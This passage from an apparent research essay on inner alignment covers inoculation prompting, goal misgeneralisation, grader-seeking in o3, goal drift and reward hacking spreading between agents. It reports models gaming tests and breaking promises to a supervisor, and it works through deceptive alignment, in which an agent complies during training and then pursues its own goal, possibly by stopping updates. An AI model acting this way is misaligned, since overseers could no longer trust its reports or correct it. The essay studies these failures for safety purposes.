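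In most of the experiments, some irrelevant prompts weakened the traits that the model showed after training, occasionally as much as a real inoculation prompt did. In the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, however, irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over better. Fixed inoculation prompts also often weakened traits that the developers wanted to keep. Using thousands of different wordings of the instruction usually restored the wanted traits, but in most cases it also restored some of the unwanted ones.

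Riché and Warncke conclude that real inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method works well, but they could not say how much. Wichers and colleagues measured a k close to 1, which supports this conclusion, since a trait tied to the training prompt would give a low k. But when Riché and Warncke ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5, using about 10,000 examples instead of about 1,700, the fixed instructions suppressed both traits.

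A trait that depends on the prompt can return unexpectedly. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The models rarely gave misaligned answers without a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation), but did so more often when the system prompt told them to be honest or truth-seeking. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

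In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's biography. Models trained on them without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the unusual format of those answers. The researchers then trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, most of these models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler, but with it they did so almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied greatly between models, and with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts triggered the behavior.

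These triggers also arise without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, with insecure code making up 20% of the data. The model seemed well behaved on standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python strings. Models seem to associate a trait with whatever distinguishes the training examples that show it, whether or not anyone intended that feature as an instruction.

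The triggers also tend to be weaker when the instruction leaves less to learn. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. The instruction later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. In two other models, the triggers were stronger when the model was less likely to produce the training answers. This agrees with the token calculation, in which unlikely answers produce a larger push. However, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not reliably protect it.

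There is also evidence that inoculation can do more than make a trait depend on a trigger. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Some of this protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. If inoculation had only made the trait depend on the prompt, the trait should have returned in full.

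In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues argue that using the same instruction on every training example creates unwanted triggers and weakens the traits developers want to keep. As a remedy, they propose a stratified method that varies what the model sees in training.

Removing a bad trait doesn't always produce the right behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely learned to correct a user's false claim about greatest common divisors, although a model free of sycophancy would need to correct such claims.

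### Supplying the trait with removable weights

Instructions can't bring out every trait. A model trained to refuse hate speech will usually refuse even when instructed to produce it in the training prompt, and no instruction can make a model use a skill it doesn't have. Riché and colleagues addressed this problem in June 2026 by replacing the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and later detach.

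In one method, researchers first train an adapter on answers that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on answers that contain both wanted and unwanted traits. Because the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

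In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. No instruction could make the model use the cipher before training, and inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in ordinary French and did not reliably learn the cipher, even though the training answers contained no ordinary French words.

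Adapters also suppressed hate speech, and sycophancy in a model without instruction training, though only partially for sycophancy, in two other tests where prompts could not bring out the trait. Across nine experiments, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. Two more complex versions kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less well. The averages are too uncertain to show how much better adapters are than the best alternatives.

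The basic adapter left no new triggers in the three experiments that tested for them, while inoculation prompting left several strong ones. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none in the adapter-trained models, though Riché and colleagues consider this weak evidence. One of the more complicated versions of the adapter left some clearly visible triggers.

These results are good evidence that supplying a trait during training can keep it out of the remaining weights, even without a training prompt that could become a trigger. A frozen adapter with random weights gave no protection, so the adapter had to contain something the model could use. But an adapter trained on an unrelated trait also had some effect, and Riché and colleagues suspect that part of what the second adapter learns works only in combination with the first. The model may still learn some of the trait, but in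 a form that stops working once the first adapter is removed.

### How close these traits are to goals

Speaking Spanish and writing in capitals are habits, since a model can have them whatever it is trying to achieve. Tastes in music and a preference for owls sound more like goals, but the researchers measured them by asking the model to state or choose a favourite, so it did not have to act on the preference.

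Reward hacking is the closest of these traits to a goal. A model that writes special code for the visible tests acts as if its goal were to pass them, and passing tests is a typical proxy for solving the problem. But a model can also write such code only because it has learned a pattern. To tell the difference, researchers could block the usual hack and see whether the model looks for another way to pass. The experiments on inoculation mostly measured single answers, so they don't show whether models persist in this way.

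Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. A model that recommends violence in answer to many different questions could have a harmful aim, or it could be playing a character that talks that way. Researchers typically ask 8 or 48 questions and have another model grade the answers. This method shows how the model talks but reveals little about what it would do over a long task.

The tests themselves would work for goals. Removing the instruction is a version of the silence test, and giving the opposite instruction is a version of the contradiction test. Some models trained by Dubiński and colleagues passed the silence test and then displayed the trait when told not to, much like the small transformers that needed to see a stored label in the prompt.

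To apply this to goals, researchers could train two agents on the same recorded journeys to red in the room with three targets. One agent would see a sign pointing to red on every journey, and the other would see a blank sign. The token calculation predicts the agent trained with blank signs will develop the stronger built-in preference for red. The other agent might go to red only when a sign mentions red.

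## What built-in and learned goals mean for inner alignment

An agent that goes to red when the sign is blank causes trouble only if red is the wrong target, while one that takes its target from the sign does so only if the sign is wrong or the agent misreads it. Knowing where a model stores its goal helps to predict what could go wrong and how developers could correct it, but it isn't enough to determine whether the model is aligned.

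Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can take in the objective that training rewards. In internalisation, training adjusts the model's own objective until the two match. In modelling, the model learns what training rewards as a fact about the world, but its own objective may differ. They expect internalisation to happen through changes to the weights, and modelling largely through the model's input. For instance, a model that forecasts technology shares might read about current AI research and work out how its own developers train it.

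This distinction is close to the one between built-in and learned goals, but not identical. A model that reads that blue is right and goes to red anyway has modelled the objective without adopting it as a learned goal. Weights can also store facts about the objective, such as which tasks usually come up, without making the objective a goal.

Neither route guarantees alignment. Training may build in a proxy for the intended objective, and a model that represents the intended objective may pursue it only while doing so serves a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the second case deceptive alignment. They expect that once a model scores well by modelling the intended objective, training will put much less pressure on the model's own objective, leaving it roughly unchanged.

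That is the hiding effect applied to goals, so the second view predicts it. To test the prediction, researchers could give a model a wrong built-in goal and then train it on prompts from which it can infer the right one perfectly, with no penalty for doing so. If training corrected the built-in goal anyway, that would count against the second view. Hubinger and colleagues also describe an opposing pressure. Working out the objective in every episode takes computation, so a penalty on time should favour models that have internalised it, as the first view would predict.

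### A proxy that stayed constant in training

The best-known example of a built-in proxy comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

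In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent with the wrong one.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, just by running into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind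 it.

A small amount of variation in training changes the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more often. By a rough calculation, if an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it in 59% of those levels, it misses at most 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere.

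A little variation isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The first view predicts that training will build in a goal that is right in every episode, but training could also build in a proxy that is equally constant. *The Inner Alignment Problem* (evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes such proxies as a way for training to do work in advance. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is far harder than being born disliking pain. A proxy saves this work only if its relationship to the objective is fairly stable, which is also the condition for the Baldwin effect.

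CoinRun is weak evidence for the Baldwin effect, though. The networks had no memory and saw one image at a time, so they could not have learned a goal during an episode as Hinton and Nowlan's organisms learned their connections. The fourth view explains the result just as well, since gradient training may favour whichever feature is easier to learn. To test the first view against the fourth, researchers could keep the coin at the right-hand end but make agents with memory spend time finding out where it is. The first view predicts that agents will have a stronger tendency to go right when this takes longer. If the tendency were equally strong however long it took, that would be evidence against the first view.

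The exact goal the weights contained is also hard to identify. The training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor's moves took the agent straight through it each of the 114 times. The two parts had learned different proxies, much as Ackley and Littman's agents could inherit an evaluation network that conflicted with their behaviour. The experiment also doesn't show that the agents searched internally for ways to achieve a goal, so it doesn't demonstrate a mesa-objective.

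### Language models that aim at the grader

In reinforcement learning for language models, the tasks and the right answers vary, but an automated grader always scores the output. A model could therefore learn to aim for a high score from the grader, as the CoinRun agents learned to aim for the end of the level.

A model that aims at approval is difficult to tell apart from one that does what its developers intend, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; the other set reverses these preferences.

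In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without it. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
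|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also tested the models on coding style, for example with a grader that prefers one way of writing a loop and users who prefer another. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models became more likely to side with the grader during training. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more obedient in general.

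The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the results don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The method also can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, the results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more sensitive to a proxy that is present in every episode. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports evidence that training on an exploitable proxy strengthens a model's internal grasp of the proxy before any hacking becomes visible, which may be an early sign of hacking.

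### A stored standard that chooses the goals

The late version of o3 kept its promises when it thought the grader valued honesty, so it had not simply learned to break them. Its weights seem to have held a standard for choosing goals, while the specific goal depended on the situation. This makes it an intermediate case between a built-in and a learned goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe a benign version called corrigible alignment, in which the model's objective points to whatever it has learned about the training objective.

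The third view predicts this kind of storage when the right goal varies but the way of recognising it stays the same. The o3 results fit that prediction, but nobody varied the range of training tasks to check whether that range was the cause. If training on a single task with one fixed answer made models just as sensitive to the grader, that would count against the third view's explanation.

*What is inner alignment?* describes the problem in terms of meta-learning. A model faces a series of new tasks and, while working on them, sees only observations o, never its reward. The training algorithm scores it afterwards with a reward r = f(o). To do well, the model has to learn its own approximation of f and use it to decide what to aim for in each task. On this account, inner misalignment means that the approximation no longer matches f in the tasks the model meets after training.

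An error in the approximation can affect every goal the model later picks up. In the room with three targets, suppose the sign shows the name of a colour on a coloured background. The name is always accurate, and in training the background always matches it, so the agent might learn to go by the background. If someone then prints the signs on random backgrounds in the same three colours, the agent will reach the right target in only a third of rooms.

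If the three colours were right equally often, an agent that always goes to red would do no better than one that follows the sign's background, but its fault would be easier to find. The agent that follows the background has no preferred colour when the sign is blank, and it changes course correctly whenever an ordinary sign changes, so it passes both the silence test and the contradiction test. Correcting it through the prompt may also fail, because the agent may follow the background of a second sign telling it to ignore backgrounds.

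Language models can make a similar mistake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 work, describes a late version of the model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

*What is inner alignment?* proposes noticing when the tasks have changed and retraining the model on the new ones, using a reward that developers trust. This should work for the agent that reads backgrounds, because it would now lose reward whenever the background was misleading. It may not work for a model whose standard is the grader's approval, because such a model can get full reward from any grader it understands. Retraining may only teach it what the new grader approves of. Højmark and colleagues raise the same concern.

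### Learned goals that drift

A goal that a model takes from its prompt is easier to correct because a user can change the prompt. But other things in the context can also change the goal. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective over a long task.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with agents that managed a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt gave an agent one goal, such as making a profit, while news stories and emails argued for another, such as cutting emissions, without ever ordering a change. The drift score is

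drift = φ₀ − φ₁

φ₀ is the fraction of available money invested in stocks suited to the assigned goal when there is no pressure, and φ₁ is the fraction under pressure. If the fraction falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

When the prompt simply told agents to maximise profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt said that profit was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions completely. In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still returned to its main goal almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

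Length alone does not seem to cause the drift. Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same total length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern their context contains, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

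Newer models resist pressure better but can pick up drift from other models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. When the other models took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned to the assigned goal. In a longer version with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully and consistently.

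Menon and colleagues also edited the system prompt halfway through, replacing the profit goal with an emissions goal but leaving the record of earlier trades. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. So a record of a model's own past actions can keep it pursuing an old goal even after the prompt clearly replaces that goal.

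Drift of this kind fits the second view. If a model can take up any goal from its context, training puts little pressure on it to store a preference between goals, and the model may follow whichever goal the context supports more strongly. Consistent drift towards the same goal, regardless of which one the prompt assigned, would count against the second view.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Their agents worked through 12 coding tasks under an instruction that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code contained arguments for the opposite. When GPT-5 mini was told to favour speed over repeated security checks, it complied at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it rarely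 gave up security.

The preference for privacy was even less visible at first. GPT-5 mini almost never disobeyed an instruction to export user records with names attached unless there were hostile comments, in which case it nearly always did. A short compliance test would have missed this preference, just as tests without the right contextual trigger missed some of the traits in the inoculation experiments. Preferences also differed between models, and Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes chose usefulness over privacy.

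These results suggest that some values are in the weights and can override a goal given in the prompt. The first view would explain this by the fact that secure code is nearly always the right choice in training. But developers may also train models directly to protect security and privacy, and the study can't separate these two explanations. It used three pairs of values, small codebases and ten runs per condition.

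### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up behaviour from their teammates. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told them not to write special code for the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

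Agents working in teams could read a record of one another's code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, but the effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

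The weights stayed fixed, so the agents must have learned the behaviour from their context. It is less clear that they learned a goal. Vaid suggests that the label may act as permission, or that the cheat may simply show agents a method that works.

There is evidence for both. When single agents learned only that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any example. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But when an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

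The cheating also carried over to new tasks. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then worked on a second problem with an empty record, so they had nothing to copy. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. This suggests they learned something more general than a piece of code, such as that passing the tests mattered more than the rule. However, in a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents and no acceptance labels, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

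The third view fits these results best. The agents' weights may hold a standard by which acceptance is a sign of what to aim for, and the context then determines what meets that standard. Evidence that the same cheat spread equally well however the record described it would count against this explanation. The labels did matter, but less than a pure version of the third view would suggest. Removing them but keeping the rest of the record reduced copying only from 81 to 74 of 84 agents.

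Differences in training may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, improved models' behaviour on tasks unlike those in training and made the models harder to push towards harmful behaviour with hostile prompts or further fine-tuning. If training builds in the right goals, they can therefore protect a model from a bad context.

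### When episodes no longer end cleanly

So far, models have lost whatever they learned during an episode once it ended. That is becoming less true of agents that run for hours, keep notes or continue to train while people use them.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes context compaction, in which a long-running agent replaces its context with a summary. It cites earlier work in which compaction often dropped the user's constraints. If the summary leaves out the goal, the agent has to rely on the goals built into its weights, so built-in goals may matter more the longer an agent runs.

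Notes can carry behaviour from one episode to the next without any change to the weights, which resembles Lamarckian inheritance. In Vaid's experiments, notes carried much less of the behaviour over than a shared conversation did. A fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it hadn't. These notes covered a single problem, and Vaid leaves open what would happen with a lasting shared memory.

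A small calculation shows why a lasting memory could make drift more serious. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of drifting in each episode. If every episode starts afresh, about 1% of episodes go wrong. Now suppose that memory preserves the drift, and that something corrects it with a probability of 4% per episode. In the long run, the share of episodes with the wrong goal is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 20%

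The agent drifts no more easily than before, but each wrong goal lasts for 25 episodes on average.

Memory should also reduce the pressure to build goals into the weights. In the room with three targets, if the right target stays the same for ten episodes and the agent remembers it, the effect is the same as a lifetime ten times as long. With episodes of 100 steps and a search that takes 5, a fixed target then does better than searching only if it is right in more than 99.5% of episodes, instead of 95%. The second view therefore predicts that agents trained with a reliable memory will store fewer specific goals in their weights than agents trained without one. Finding that they store just as many would count against that view.

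Hubinger and colleagues point out that if developers train a model without memory and then deploy it with memory, the accumulated memories are a change from the training conditions, even if the tasks stay the same. Memory during training could also help a model work out what its developers reward before training has aligned the model's own objective. An agent that keeps running can also change the tasks it receives. *What is inner alignment?* gives the hypothetical example of a game-playing model that drives away its usual players with toxic language, then misunderstands the goals of the games that the remaining players prefer.

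Continued weight updates would let the outer loop capture more of what an agent learns in use. If developers trained a model on a team's successful cheats but left out the record that prompted them, the model might learn to cheat even without that record, as in context distillation.

Continued training could also discourage deception. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible, while training rewards corner A. There are two training episodes and three more after training ends. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it waits, going to A in both training episodes, it reaches B three times afterwards. With m episodes after training, waiting brings m visits to B, so waiting is better only if m is greater than 1. If training never ended, the agent would gain nothing by waiting,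 unless it expected to find a way to stop the updates.

But further training does not always remove a goal already in the weights. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to find a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The researchers then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

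The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even if the second goal did not share them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, that feature became more valuable and the agent learned to value the new goal's other feature much less. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

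The fourth view predicts that old goals will persist in this way. The second stage contained only the new goal object, so a network that still preferred the old one lost no reward, and gradient descent put little pressure on that preference. If such preferences reliably faded during later training that never penalised them, that would count against the fourth view's claim that trained models lack the genetic drift that wears away unused traits in a population. These were small networks in simple mazes, but the result suggests that developers who want to replace a built-in goal should train the model in situations where the old and new goals conflict.
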